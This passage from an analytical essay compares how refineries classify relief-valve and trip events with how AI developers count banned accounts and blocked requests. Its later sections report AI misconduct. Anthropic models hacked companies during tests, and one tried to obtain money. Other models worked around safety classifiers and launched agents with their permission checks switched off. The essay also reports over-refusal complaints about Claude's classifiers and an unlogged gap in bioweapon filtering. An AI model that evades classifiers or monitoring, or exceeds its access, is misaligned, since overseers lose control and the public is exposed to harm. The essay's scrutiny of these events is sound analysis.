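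Reclassifying a lift or trip as an equipment fault need not remove it from the near-miss count. CCPS's near-miss list also includes relief devices that fail a bench test at their set point and failed tests of automatic shutdowns. A plant that follows the whole list should still record a drifted sensor or a faulty valve as a near miss once a test confirms the fault. The event would drop out altogether only at a plant that counts demands and ignores test failures.

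### Planned work, equipment protection and grouped events

API counts a release only if it was unplanned or uncontrolled. In one CCPS example, an operator drains 20 barrels of oil from a vessel into an open collection system. This is not an event if he does it on purpose to clean the vessel, but it is a Tier 2 event if it happens by accident. In another example, 350 kg of nitrogen escapes in ten minutes while workers remove a faulty relief valve. The amount is over the Tier 2 limit, but CCPS treats the release as planned and controlled because the company had expected it and had protected the workers.

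API treats every discharge from a relief valve as unplanned, so a site cannot exclude one by calling it planned. It also treats an operator's emergency release of pressure as unplanned, but a site could still argue that a release was routine work. An operator may open the same valve because the pressure is climbing or to prepare the vessel for maintenance. A work permit dated before the venting would show that it was planned, whereas one written the next day would show very little.

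A third reason not to count a shutdown is that it protected only the machine. CCPS excludes mechanical shutdown systems that protect equipment and have no role in preventing a loss of containment. A shutdown that keeps a motor from overheating is a clear example. A compressor trip on high vibration is harder to classify. It prevents an expensive repair, but it may also prevent a gas release through a broken seal. The exclusion should apply only if the vibration could not cause a release.

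Engineers can exclude all of a device's trips from the demand count at once, typically when they draw up the list of safety trips. If they put a vibration trip on the equipment list, every future trip of that device stays out of the count without being reclassified. Someone auditing individual trip reports could easily miss this decision, because each report would correctly follow the list.

The number of events also depends on how people group them. In a CCPS example, a backflow of heavy oil lifts several vents at once and leaks through a cracked drain line, and CCPS counts the drain line separately from the vents. CCPS counts one release when several relief devices open in stages as one system, and separate releases when the devices are on separate lines and vessels. This rule applies to releases and not to demands, so four valves that open together on one vessel can be one release and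 four lifts. A plant that applies the rule to demands will have a lower total than one that counts every lift.

### Evidence that someone reclassified an event

People with an interest in the count could use any of these choices to lower it, but that does not show that anybody has. The CCPS examples are worked questions for companies that want to classify correctly, and several of them correct a reader who had chosen a tier too high. In one, a company had put a 20-gallon diesel spill in Tier 1 because it lasted two minutes, a rate of 10 gallons a minute. The one-hour limit is 14 barrels, or 588 gallons, which averages 9.8 gallons a minute. CCPS's answer is to compare the 20 gallons with the full 588-gallon limit.

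Proving deliberate misclassification would take evidence that an honest mistake could not easily explain. For example, a manager might have changed the estimate between the first report and the final classification without new data, or a company might have assumed that leaks lasted two hours only when a one-hour assumption would have meant Tier 1. Estimates could also cluster just under a limit. If a company recorded 20 leaks between 400 and 500 kg and two between 500 and 600 kg, chance would be a poor explanation, because nothing about a real leak makes it likely to stop just short of 500 kg. Few single plants have enough leaks for this test to work.

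Five blowdown drum incidents at Texas City were recorded as environmental releases. The legal duty to report such releases is enough to explain this, so the case resembles reclassification but is not a clear example of it.

### The federal rule for refineries

API's tiers are an industry standard. Air-pollution law can attach penalties to the number of releases, and the way an operator classifies each release then has a price. In December 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) added such a rule for refineries. It covers pressure relief devices that discharge to the atmosphere, and a matching rule covers emergency flaring. After each release, the operator has to find the root cause and correct it. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2024) gives three ways in which releases from relief devices become a violation:

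- One release is enough if the cause was poor maintenance or operator error.
- Two releases from the same unit within three years are enough if they had the same root cause.
- Three releases from the same unit are enough whatever the causes, a test that EPA also calls "three strikes".

Until 2024, a release did not count towards any of these if the root cause was *force majeure*, an event outside the operator's control such as extreme weather. The operator itself decided on the root cause and reported it.

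The stated cause could therefore change how a release was treated. Suppose a valve opens during a storm because a level controller has failed. If the operator blames poor maintenance of the controller, the release is immediately a violation. If the operator blames a random instrument fault, it is a first strike. Before 2024 the operator could also have blamed the storm, and the release would not have counted. A third release from other causes is a violation, but operators could attribute any number of releases to force majeure.

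Environmental groups had opposed the rule's treatment of relief devices from the start. In February 2016 the legal organisation Earthjustice petitioned EPA for eleven groups, including Air Alliance Houston and the Sierra Club, complaining that EPA had changed the provisions after the public comment period. EPA reopened the matter and issued its decisions in February 2020. Earthjustice petitioned again that April and disputed, among other points, EPA's view that the standards applied continuously. It also asked EPA to reconsider the force majeure allowances in two similar rules, one for ethylene plants and one for other organic chemical plants.

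EPA denied the refinery petition in September 2020, then agreed in April 2022 to reconsider the force majeure exclusion. When EPA proposed removing the exclusion in 2023, one supportive commenter argued that an emission standard must apply at all times and that the exclusion suspends it. To meet that requirement, the commenter said, EPA would have to treat every uncontrolled release from a relief device as a violation.

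Opponents of removing the force majeure exclusion argued that a plant should not be liable for events beyond its control. They also objected that EPA's evidence covered only three years of reports from refineries in Texas and Louisiana. They wanted a longer period because force majeure events are rare, and they pointed out that the change would also affect chemical plants. One commenter said that difficulty of enforcement was not a rational basis for dropping the exclusion, and that the small number of force majeure events showed that companies were not abusing it. Another feared that more violations would create extra work for local authorities.

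EPA removed the exclusion for refineries and both groups of chemical plants in April 2024, effective 60 days later. It rejected the argument that the exclusion made the standard discontinuous, because other parts of the standard still applied at all times. EPA said it removed the exclusion because some operators "may seek to use" it to avoid violations and disruptive repairs, and because the agency had to check whether they had applied the definition properly. It defended the three years of data on the grounds that the refinery standards had been in effect only that long. It also said that the commenters who mentioned severe weather had given no details of any release that the weather had caused.

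EPA identified an incentive to misuse the force majeure label, but its evidence suggests that few operators did so. If refineries had routinely blamed the weather for their own failures, their reports would have contained many force majeure claims, and EPA found few. This is fairly good evidence against widespread abuse of that label in two states, but it doesn't show whether operators chose honestly among the other causes.

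The operator still chooses the root cause, so EPA slightly overstated the change when it also said that compliance would now depend purely on the number of events by unit and root cause. A first release is not a violation if the operator attributes it to something other than poor maintenance or operator error, and a second is not a violation if its cause differs from the first. After the removal, though, choosing favourable causes can excuse at most two releases from a unit. If a hurricane opens a valve, the release now counts, but EPA can still decide not to take action and the company can defend itself in court. Blame is now judged when a penalty is considered, and the operator no longer judges it alone.

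As of October 2026, there is no sign of a later amendment restoring the exclusion. Anyone relying on the rule should still check the refinery provision in the current Code of Federal Regulations, 40 CFR 63.648(j).

### The Bay Area rule and the Valero refinery

The Bay Area Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in the San Francisco Bay Area, imposes a consequence at the second release. Its rule, *Episodic Releases from Pressure Relief Devices at Refineries and Chemical Plants* (2021), defines a release event as more than 10 pounds (4.5 kg) of pollutants from a relief device to the atmosphere. Gas that goes to a recovery or disposal system that removes at least 95% of the organic compounds does not count.

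After a first release event at a refinery, the company has 90 days to analyse the failure and carry out a new hazard study, which must consider whether controls would be feasible and worth their cost. Within 120 days it must fit every relief device on that piece of equipment with a tamperproof indicator, such as a flag, that shows when the device has opened. If the same equipment has a second release event within five years, the company has one year to connect the devices involved, and any that work in parallel with them, to a recovery or disposal system.

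Releases are much harder to keep out of this count than out of API's. A valve that discharges 0.15 kg a second passes the 10-pound limit in about half a minute. The gas counts wherever it goes, so the 540 kg lift that dispersed above the plant and fell into neither of API's upper tiers would be a release event here. A company that wants to exclude an event has to argue that the valve opened only briefly, or that the release belonged to different equipment. The district makes such arguments easier to check by requiring a written report within 30 days that gives the amount released to two significant digits and the assumptions behind it.

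The incentive to keep a release from counting is strongest when a refinery already has one release event on file. The first release leads to studies and indicators, but the second can lead to new pipework and a larger recovery system. The refinery therefore has a good deal to gain from estimating the next release at 9 pounds instead of 11.

The five-year period begins when the district receives the company's plan for preventing further releases. On a literal reading, a refinery that never reports a first release never sends this plan, so the period never starts.

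On 10 August 2023 the Bay Area Air Quality Management District (2023) announced that it was asking its independent Hearing Board for an abatement order to force the Valero refinery in Benicia to end violations. The order would require controls on eight relief devices on the refinery's hydrogen compressor unit. According to the district, some of them had been subject to the requirement for more than a decade. Morris (2023) reported the district's estimate that the violations had caused 165 tons of illegal emissions.

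The district found the alleged violations while investigating the refinery's hydrogen system. That investigation had already led to another order, which the Bay Area Air Quality Management District (2022) said was to stop unreported emissions. In NBC Bay Area's *Air district seeks abatement order from Valero refinery in Benicia*, the district's chief counsel, Alexander Crockett, said that Valero had monitored the releases from the relief devices and "knew all along what was coming out" but had not reported them. Valero did not respond to the broadcaster's request for comment.

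The accusation is that Valero failed to report releases. Crockett did not say that the company had understated their size or given a false cause. If he was right about the monitoring, the refinery had detected the releases and probably recorded them, but no one outside it could count them. EPA separately alleged that Valero had failed to report releases of hazardous substances immediately, and reached a $1.2 million settlement with the company in April 2023. The settlement also required Valero to modify several relief valves.

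The state's air regulator, the district and Valero signed a separate agreement, the California Air Resources Board's *CARB-BAAQMD-Valero Settlement Agreement* (2024). It cites the relief device rule, so these devices were probably part of the dispute. It also states that hydrogen and steam are not regulated emissions unless they contain an air contaminant, and that methane counts towards organic emissions under one of the district's regulations but not under another. Staff who believed that a vent on hydrogen equipment released little except hydrogen could have classed its releases as outside the rules. Nothing public shows that anyone at Benicia reasoned this way. If someone did, what the district saw as a failure to report would have begun as a decision about classification.

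## Why AI developers gain from large totals of blocked requests

Valero allegedly stayed silent about releases it had measured, but some AI developers announce comparable events themselves. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, publishes the number of accounts it has banned, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, describes scams and propaganda campaigns it has cut off. A harmful request is a demand on a safety system, just as a pressure rise in a vessel is. But people blame the plant for a pressure rise and the user for a harmful request, so a developer can take credit for a large number of blocked requests.

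### Anthropic's total of banned accounts

Anthropic reports its bans every six months on its Transparency Hub, a set of web pages about its safety practices. It reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, February 2025), 690,000 for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, August 2025), 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026) and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, July 2026).

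| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals per 100 bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 3.3 |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 5.1 |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 3.6 |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 3.5 |

These figures count accounts, so nobody can calculate the number of blocked requests from them. If a classifier blocks an answer and Anthropic takes no action against the user, the total stays the same. An account adds one to the total whether it sent one harmful request or a thousand, and someone who opens 500 accounts to run a scam can add 500.

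Not every ban follows a harmful request, either. In both 2026 editions of the hub, Anthropic says it may ban users who break its Usage Policy, its consumer or commercial terms, or its Supported Region Policy, which limits the countries where people may use Claude. The 2025 editions named only the Usage Policy, so the totals may not be comparable. A student who signs up from an unsupported country and asks for help with an essay could be banned without having made a demand on a safeguard in the sense used here.

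Location can still matter to safety. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on a document Anthropic published that August, quotes the company's definition of a "distillation attack", in which someone gets around controls such as the regional limits and collects Claude's answers in bulk to train another model. That model might have Claude's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. A ban for being in the wrong country could therefore be trivial or important, and the hub doesn't show how many bans were of each kind.

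The number of bans grew almost eightfold in six months. Anthropic may have had more users, a larger share of abusive users, more automated sign-ups, or better detection. The hub doesn't give the total number of accounts, so readers can't calculate the share banned. If, to use invented numbers, Claude had 50 million accounts in late 2025 and 400 million in early 2026, the share banned would have been just under 3% both times. If the number of accounts had only doubled, to 100 million, the share would have risen from 2.9% to 11.4%.

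Anthropic publishes one clue to its errors, the number of bans it reverses on appeal. It reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, or 10.6% of the appeals it received, up from 1,700, or 3.3%, in the previous half-year. Reversals grew about 25-fold while bans grew eightfold. Either a larger share of the new bans fell on innocent users or the people reviewing appeals became more lenient.

If the reviewers judged correctly, Anthropic wrongly banned at least 42,000 accounts. An upper figure is harder to estimate. Applying the 10.6% to all 11.4 million bans gives about 1.2 million, which is probably too high, because an innocent user is more likely to appeal than a scammer with many other accounts. On the other hand, some innocent users will have switched to a competitor instead of appealing. The hub has no estimate of how many harmful accounts Anthropic never banned.

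The child safety figures on the same page are more informative because Anthropic sorts them by method. In the first half of 2026 it sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects such reports in the United States. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for previously unknown images, and 193 concerned grooming, trafficking and similar dangers. The remaining 254 have no category. Hash matches are rarely wrong, but a classifier may mistake a harmless photograph for abuse, so the breakdown lets readers see which part of the total is less certain.

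Developers publish some figures because a law requires it. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only certain features of Claude.ai, the company's chat website, from May to December 2025. It includes web addresses that an outside search provider blocked at Anthropic's direction, so it measures a different kind of action from the ban total.

### OpenAI's case studies

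OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes seven individual operations, and its executive summary contains no total of bans or refusals. The report mostly gives quantities in words. For example, a "cluster" of ChatGPT accounts and one business customer ran a romance scam, probably from Cambodia, that targeted Indonesian men. A "small set" of accounts, probably in China, drafted emails to US officials.

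The romance scam shows how a ban can look like a success even though the safeguards had been failing for some time. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a fake dating agency, translate messages between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and write daily reports listing how much they hoped to take from each victim. Some users gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked for tax advice. OpenAI thinks the operation was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month.

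Many of these requests, such as those for translations, would have looked harmless on their own. But any request that was plainly part of the fraud was a demand, and ChatGPT answered it. A total of banned accounts would count the case as a few successes and leave out every answer ChatGPT gave before the bans.

In another case, ChatGPT did refuse to help a user with links to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese prime minister. Bloomberg reported this under the headline *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). According to OpenAI's own report, though, the same user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help.

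When a relief valve opens, the pressure falls, but a person refused by a chatbot can use another chatbot or go ahead without one, and the developer usually never learns what happened. A count of refusals therefore measures harms prevented only if the people refused had no alternative.

### What a developer gains from a large number

A plant can lose days of output to a trip, but a developer loses almost nothing by blocking a request. If the block comes before the model has begun to answer, it saves the computing power the answer would have used. A developer that bans a scammer loses at most one subscription. As long as the request really was harmful, the developer faces little of the production pressure that discourages a refinery from recording trips.

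A large total also gives a company something to show policymakers and customers. Anthropic (2026) introduces the Transparency Hub as an account of how it is meeting its voluntary commitments and invites comments from policymakers. Outsiders cannot easily check whether a company is keeping a promise to watch for misuse, and 11.4 million bans sound like proof of hard work. The number could also reassure business customers who worry about what their staff or clients might do with a chatbot. The total can have these effects even if people don't know how many users the company has.

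The companies give public-spirited reasons for publishing. Anthropic says on the hub that it wants to enable "meaningful public dialogue about AI platform safety". OpenAI says it shares its findings so that the industry and wider society can recognise and avoid threats. These reasons are more convincing for the case studies than for a bare total. Another company can search its own accounts for the tactics that OpenAI describes, but it learns nothing useful from the number 11.4 million. Public dialogue would also be better informed if the companies published the number of accounts alongside the total.

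Accounts of misuse can also direct blame at outsiders, with the developer as the one who caught them. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, gives code names to the outsiders the company caught abusing Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes some of them. Two people whom Anthropic described as undergraduates in Hunan, China, used swarms of AI agents against about fifty organisations and took citizens' records from a government agency. A consultant in Mali used Claude as his engineering workforce to build a surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards.

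Who is blamed for the events predicts whether people will inflate or suppress a count better than the type of industry does. Refineries also have reason to prefer events with an outside cause, as under EPA's old force majeure exclusion. But an outside cause such as a storm only excuses the refinery, while a company that catches a hacker gets credit for it.

Developers do gain credit from a large total, but less than it first seems. A reader of the Mali case may be more struck by what one subscriber built with Claude than by Anthropic's discovery of it. A very large number of bans may also make customers wonder why the service attracts so many criminals. The gain depends, too, on readers not asking how long each user had been active before the ban.

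### The lack of evidence for deliberate inflation

Nothing in these disclosures or in press reports about them shows that Anthropic or OpenAI deliberately inflated a total. The incentive is an inference from the companies' position, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence from Texas City, where federal investigators could read what refinery staff had written about the fear of reporting. Outsiders mostly have only the ban totals that developers chose to publish.

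Some features of the published totals fit the incentive to report large numbers. Anthropic puts the number of bans first on its page, combines bans made on several grounds in one figure and leaves out the number of accounts. Each choice also has an innocent explanation. A company may regard its user numbers as a trade secret, and a detailed breakdown of bans by reason could help abusers learn which behaviour gets noticed.

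Other features of Anthropic's reporting are evidence against inflated counts. Anthropic reported 690,000 bans right after a half-year with 1.1 million, though it could have chosen a figure that had risen. It also publishes the number of successful appeals, and the latest number is unflattering. A company that wanted the largest possible figure could count every blocked request instead of bans, since one persistent user can produce hundreds of blocked requests before being banned.

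The dates of the bans would be better evidence. If a company banned accounts in bulk in the last two weeks of June and then quietly restored many of them in July, that would strongly suggest the reporting deadline prompted the bans. A message from a manager asking for a bigger number before the next edition of the hub would confirm the motive.

### Users who want fewer blocks

A developer loses little by blocking harmful requests, but it risks losing paying customers when a safeguard blocks their ordinary work. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* (2026) summarises a report by the technology news site The Register on such a case. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.7 with an updated classifier to enforce its usage rules. Users complained that the classifier flagged normal software development, work on the structure of biological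 molecules, and teaching material on computer security. Some said that Claude refused prompts in Russian. Others found that the classifier blocked them even though Anthropic had approved them for security work.

Complaints about the coding tool Claude Code had been growing since October 2025 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. In April 2026 users filed more than 30 reports of this kind. That is a small number for a widely used product, but like a count of brief lifts, it includes only the cases that somebody wrote down. Most people whose request fails will rephrase it or give up rather than file a report.

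Developers respond to this pressure in public. In the system card released with its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reports "very low rates of over-refusal", meaning that the models seldom refuse harmless prompts in the areas its usage rules cover. A developer thus looks best with many bans and few refusals of harmless requests. The two claims are compatible because the refusal rate comes from test prompts and the bans come from real users. The test shows little about how often the separate classifiers block real customers by mistake.

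Criticism from users can increase the number of blocks. WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* reports that Anthropic had hidden a safeguard against using Claude for certain kinds of AI development, such as optimising chips for a foreign adversary, and made it visible after criticism. Anthropic explained that a hidden safeguard is harder to probe, so the company can aim it narrowly. A visible one has to cover more ground, so more harmless requests will trigger it. Anthropic promised to make its classifiers more precise, but until it does, the number of blocks will be higher than before even if nobody sends more harmful requests.

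The pressures to block more and to block less both act on a classifier's threshold, because lowering it blocks more harmful and more harmless requests. Identifiable customers complain about blocked harmless requests within days, while the benefit of a larger published total is diffuse and comes twice a year. So the push to block less may well be stronger in day-to-day decisions about a classifier.

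### Events that the developer's own model causes

Sometimes the danger comes from the developer's own product instead of an outsider. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, can itself do something dangerous that the safeguards then have to contain. The developer is then in the same position as a plant operator whose safety valve has opened. If blame determines whether people inflate or understate a count, developers would be slower to disclose these events and more inclined to understate their number.

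Companies that ban a few million scammers do not receive letters like the one US Representative Greg Casar and other signatories sent to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 10 August 2026. The letter (Rep. Casar's office, 2026) concerns three incidents in which Anthropic's models had hacked companies without Anthropic knowing. The signatories called the incidents "deeply troubling", raised the possibility of negligence, and complained that Anthropic had not released the relevant logs. In a follow-up, Rep. Casar's office listed questions Anthropic had not fully answered, including how one of its models had tried to obtain money and how close it had come.

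The timing of the disclosure fits poor detection better than concealment. According to thezvi, Anthropic did not notice the three incidents until it carried out a large review of past tests, prompted by news that OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. But Anthropic could have done the review earlier. A developer that doesn't look for its own models' misconduct leaves incidents uncounted, like a plant manager who postpones fitting a sensor to a relief valve.

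What the review counted is in dispute. The follow-up letter says Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs, and asks which models, period and types of test they covered and whether the three incidents were the only ones. Thezvi describes them as runs in which the model had unintended access to the internet. If he is right, about one in 47,000 runs with such access led to a break-in. If the number includes runs without it, the rate among those that had it was higher. Casar's questions about what the total includes would be just as useful for the 11.4 million bans.

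Anthropic gives a total with no denominator for its users' misconduct, but has reported its own models' misconduct as a rate. In the system card for a later model, Mythos 5.1, it reports rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers, and very rare ones in which it started other agents with their permission checks switched off. These occurred in "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions", a completion being one response by the model. If Anthropic had monitored 100 million completions, just under 0.01% would be almost 10,000 cases, which sounds worse. A rate is more useful for judging the model, so Anthropic may have had a good reason to choose it, but an incentive to look vigilant about users and safe about models would produce the same choice.

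A count also depends on how much is monitored. According to Thezvi's summary, when Anthropic monitors the use of its models inside the company, it checks all of some kinds of traffic but only a sample of others, in some cases 0.02%. A second stage of automatic filtering then cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the cases Anthropic measured, it also discarded most of the real alarms. Staff read roughly 50 records a week. The final count will be far lower than the number of events, mainly because nobody could read everything.

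Anthropic has nevertheless disclosed a good deal that makes it look bad. In October 2024, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for handling dangerous models, it listed four occasions on which it had fallen short. It hoped that sharing this would help other companies manage their own risks. One of the four was a set of tests that finished three days late, which is easy to admit. Anthropic (2026) made regular Risk Reports part of the policy in February 2026, and the second report, published on 14 August 2026, disclosed much more serious lapses.

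The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes how Anthropic tested the draft report by giving one of its Claude models access to internal messages, documents and code, and having it review part of the report for omissions. In the review, which Anthropic published, the model criticised the company for entirely redacting one of the most informative incidents about how its models behave. The review also revealed that senior staff had disagreed about raising the company's estimate of the risk from misbehaving models from "very low" to "low". Both details suggest some reluctance, but Anthropic raised the estimate and called the criticisms fair.

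Anthropic also got some credit for its candour. Thezvi, who attacks many of the report's arguments, calls himself "a big fan" of it and says that Anthropic revealed failures it could have kept quiet. He adds that his approval depends on the published failures being typical of all the failures, which an outsider cannot check. At Texas City, by contrast, people expected punishment for bad news and had little reason to expect thanks. A developer whose reputation depends on being careful can gain something by admitting a mistake, at least while its rivals admit fewer.

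### The conversations that nobody screened

The most serious disclosure in the August report concerned a gap in Anthropic's defences against biological weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with classifiers meant to block answers that could help someone build such a weapon. According to The Next Web, from then until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to the models and judge their answers so that Anthropic can improve the models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges.

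The cause was a software flag meant only for Anthropic's internal use. Traffic with this flag skipped both the blocking and the logging, so reviewers received no warning and there was no record of a missed block. Outside firms had hired and vetted the contractors, and Anthropic conceded that the vetting at many of these firms could not have stopped a would-be weapon maker. It thought such a person could probably have got a job there testing the models' defences.

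Anthropic's published totals do not show this gap, which was open during parts of three of its half-yearly reporting periods. It announced 690,000, 1.45 million and 11.4 million bans in those periods. A reader could have taken the rising totals as a sign of tighter control while 12 million exchanges a month went through with no biological filter. Only screened traffic can produce blocks and bans, so a developer could switch off screening for a whole class of users and still report a record number.

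A plant could likewise record no relief valve lifts for a year if someone had closed off the pipe to the valve, though its pressure gauge would still show dangerous pressure. At Anthropic, the flag removed both the protection and the usual record, leaving only the raw text of the conversations.

Anthropic could search that text afterwards. It had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything the contractors had typed and flag harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 conversations as high risk, about one for every 111,000 exchanges. Anthropic's own teams, which used the same system, had produced 757 of them. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations. They found no clear misuse, but a handful of the conversations might have had both peaceful and harmful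 uses.

This is reasonably good evidence that no contractor openly asked for help with a weapon. It is weaker evidence that none did so while disguising the purpose, because staff read only 92 conversations and relied on the model to pick out nearly all of them. Because so few were flagged, a working filter would hardly have changed a total in the millions, and the gap would not have been visible in Anthropic's figures.

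Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. Thezvi accepts that long exchanges are probably more dangerous but doubts that short ones are safe. He argues that someone trying to build a weapon may be stuck on a single step, and that one answer could be enough to get past it. They disagree about how weapon projects fail, and counting conversations or flags cannot settle that.

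The timing of the disclosure does not show that Anthropic concealed the gap. Its first *Risk Report* (2026) appeared in February, while the gap was still open, and the company now says it had not considered the human feedback platforms as a source of risk when it wrote the report. Anthropic closed the gap in April and disclosed it in August, in its next scheduled report. Outsiders cannot tell from the date whether the company was following its routine or putting off bad news. Anthropic also raised its February verdict on the risk from "very low" to "low", which is evidence against concealment.

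Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that other, similar gaps existed. thezvi agrees and thinks this is the right worry. If someone told him they had got past the classifiers, he would think it quite possible that they had found a route the classifiers did not cover, rather than fooled them with clever wording.

A second incident from the same report supports him. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had obtained an access key and were using models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks they could use Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, with no biological classifier blocking its answers. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and, after searching the logs, thought the risk was low.

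## How a threshold setting decides the count

Anthropic's flag switched the filter off for contractors, which stopped the count for them. Even when a filter is running, the number of blocks still depends heavily on its threshold. The developer chooses that threshold, much as a plant chooses the pressure that triggers a trip.

### Blocks and base rates

A classifier scores some harmless requests higher than some harmful ones, so no threshold separates the two perfectly.

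The number of blocks follows from four quantities:

blocked = N × [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR]

N is the number of requests, and p is the *base rate*, the share of requests that are truly harmful. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful requests that the classifier blocks, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless requests that it blocks.

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a month and 1 in 100,000 is harmful, which makes 100 harmful requests. With invented but plausible error rates, two settings give these results:

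| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 90% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Harmful requests blocked | 90 | 80 |
| Harmless requests blocked | about 50,000 | about 5,000 |
| Total blocked | about 50,090 | about 5,080 |
| Harmful requests answered | 10 | 20 |

Raising the threshold cuts the total by 90%, but the number of harmful requests caught falls by only 11%. Someone who used the total to measure attempted misuse would think that misuse had fallen by 90%, although the service received the same 100 harmful requests and answered twice as many of them.

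The total also changes very little when the real danger changes. If harmful requests doubled to 200, the low setting would block about 50,180 requests instead of 50,090, a rise of 0.2%. Growth of 2% in ordinary use would add about 1,000 blocks and hide that rise.

The total number of blocks is more informative when harm is common. Harmful requests make up half of all blocks when the base rate is roughly the false positive rate divided by the true positive rate, which is about 1 in 180 at the low setting and 1 in 1,600 at the high one. Scam accounts opened in bulk could well be that common. People trying to build a biological weapon are surely rarer, so nearly all blocks by a filter against them will be mistakes unless its false positive rate is extremely low.

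### Amazon's million reports

Amazon's reports of child abuse material are a real example of the same arithmetic. In 2025 the company scanned billions of items from the public web before training AI models on them. Its tool flagged 1,098,047 as possible child abuse material, which Amazon removed and reported to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). In a letter of 22 April to Senator Charles Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Amazon (2026) said that human reviewers had since confirmed 4,376 of them. The other 1,093,671, or 99.60%, were false positives, and Amazon retracted those reports.

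In The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg article, a company spokesperson said that Amazon intentionally used an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything, and that it produced a high percentage of false positives.

Amazon's tool used hash matching, which is rarely wrong when it accepts only identical fingerprints. Some tools also accept similar fingerprints, so that a resized copy of an image still matches, and a threshold sets how similar they must be. Amazon's mention of a threshold suggests that its tool worked this way.

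The tool's error rate per item was nevertheless low. If "billions" meant two billion, the false positive rate was about 0.055%, close to the high-threshold setting in the table, and about 1 in 457,000 items was confirmed. With a base rate that low, even a tool that correctly clears 99.9% of harmless images produces reports that are almost all wrong. Amazon doesn't report how many confirmed images a stricter threshold would have missed, so outsiders can't judge whether the loose setting was justified.

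Amazon had little reason to tighten the threshold. Discarding a million items out of billions hardly affects a training set, and US law requires companies to report suspected abuse material, so a missed image probably worried Amazon more than a false report. NCMEC had to handle the resulting reports. Fallon McNulty, who runs its reporting line, told Bloomberg that they were "inactionable" because Amazon had supplied almost nothing about where the material came from. Amazon could have checked the items before reporting them. At ten seconds each, a million items would take one person about 3,000 hours, or less than two years of work.

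The count was deliberately high, but the incentive to look vigilant doesn't explain it very well, because it brought Amazon criticism instead of credit. McNulty called it an outlier and said it raised questions about the company's safeguards, while other companies had together made only "a handful" of reports about their training data. Caution and the minor consequences of being wrong explain the count better.

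The total misled people anyway. NCMEC received 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than a million in 2025, and Amazon's false positives account for most of the last jump. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law at Stanford University, traced one misunderstanding to a box marked "Generative AI", which was ticked on nearly half a million reports in the first half of 2025. A *New York Times* headline described AI-generated abuse images as flooding the internet, but at least 78% of the ticked reports came from Amazon and involved no AI-generated images. The commentary mistakenly described Amazon's reports as matches with known abuse images, which nearly all of them turned out not to be.

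Amazon now publishes separate 2025 totals for its services, with 1,120,171 reports of suspected abuse material and 26,500 of confirmed abuse material. It has added filters to its detection system, and people now check what the system finds on the public web before Amazon reports it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* credits the senator's inquiry with these changes and with the review of old reports. The inquiry may deserve less credit for the review, because Amazon gave its results only two weeks after Grassley's letter. With the new filters and checks, Amazon's total for 2026 should be far smaller even if the web contains just as much abuse material.

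### Raising a trip's set point

A trip's threshold is its *set point*. Suppose the pressure in a vessel would pass 10 bar 12 times a year, and that high peaks are rarer than low ones in a regular way, so that the number falls by a factor of about 2.7 for every extra 0.5 bar. The number of excursions a year that would pass a pressure x, if no trip interfered, is then

excursions above x = 12 × e^(−(x − 10) / 0.5)

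A trip set at 10 bar acts 12 times a year. Raising the set point to 10.5 bar cuts that to about 4.4. Suppose also that the vessel's relief valve opens at 12 bar. Without a trip, the pressure would still reach 12 bar about 0.22 times a year, or once every four and a half years, because the set point doesn't affect what makes the pressure rise.

Fewer demands mean fewer accidents only if the set point stays the same. Suppose the trip fails once in 23 demands, like the one in Goteti's example. Multiplying demands by that chance of failure shows expected failures dropping from 0.52 to 0.19 a year when the set point moves. But most of those failures would have been harmless, since the pressure would have settled before 12 bar. Failures in which the pressure goes on to 12 bar stay at about 0.01 a year, or one a century.

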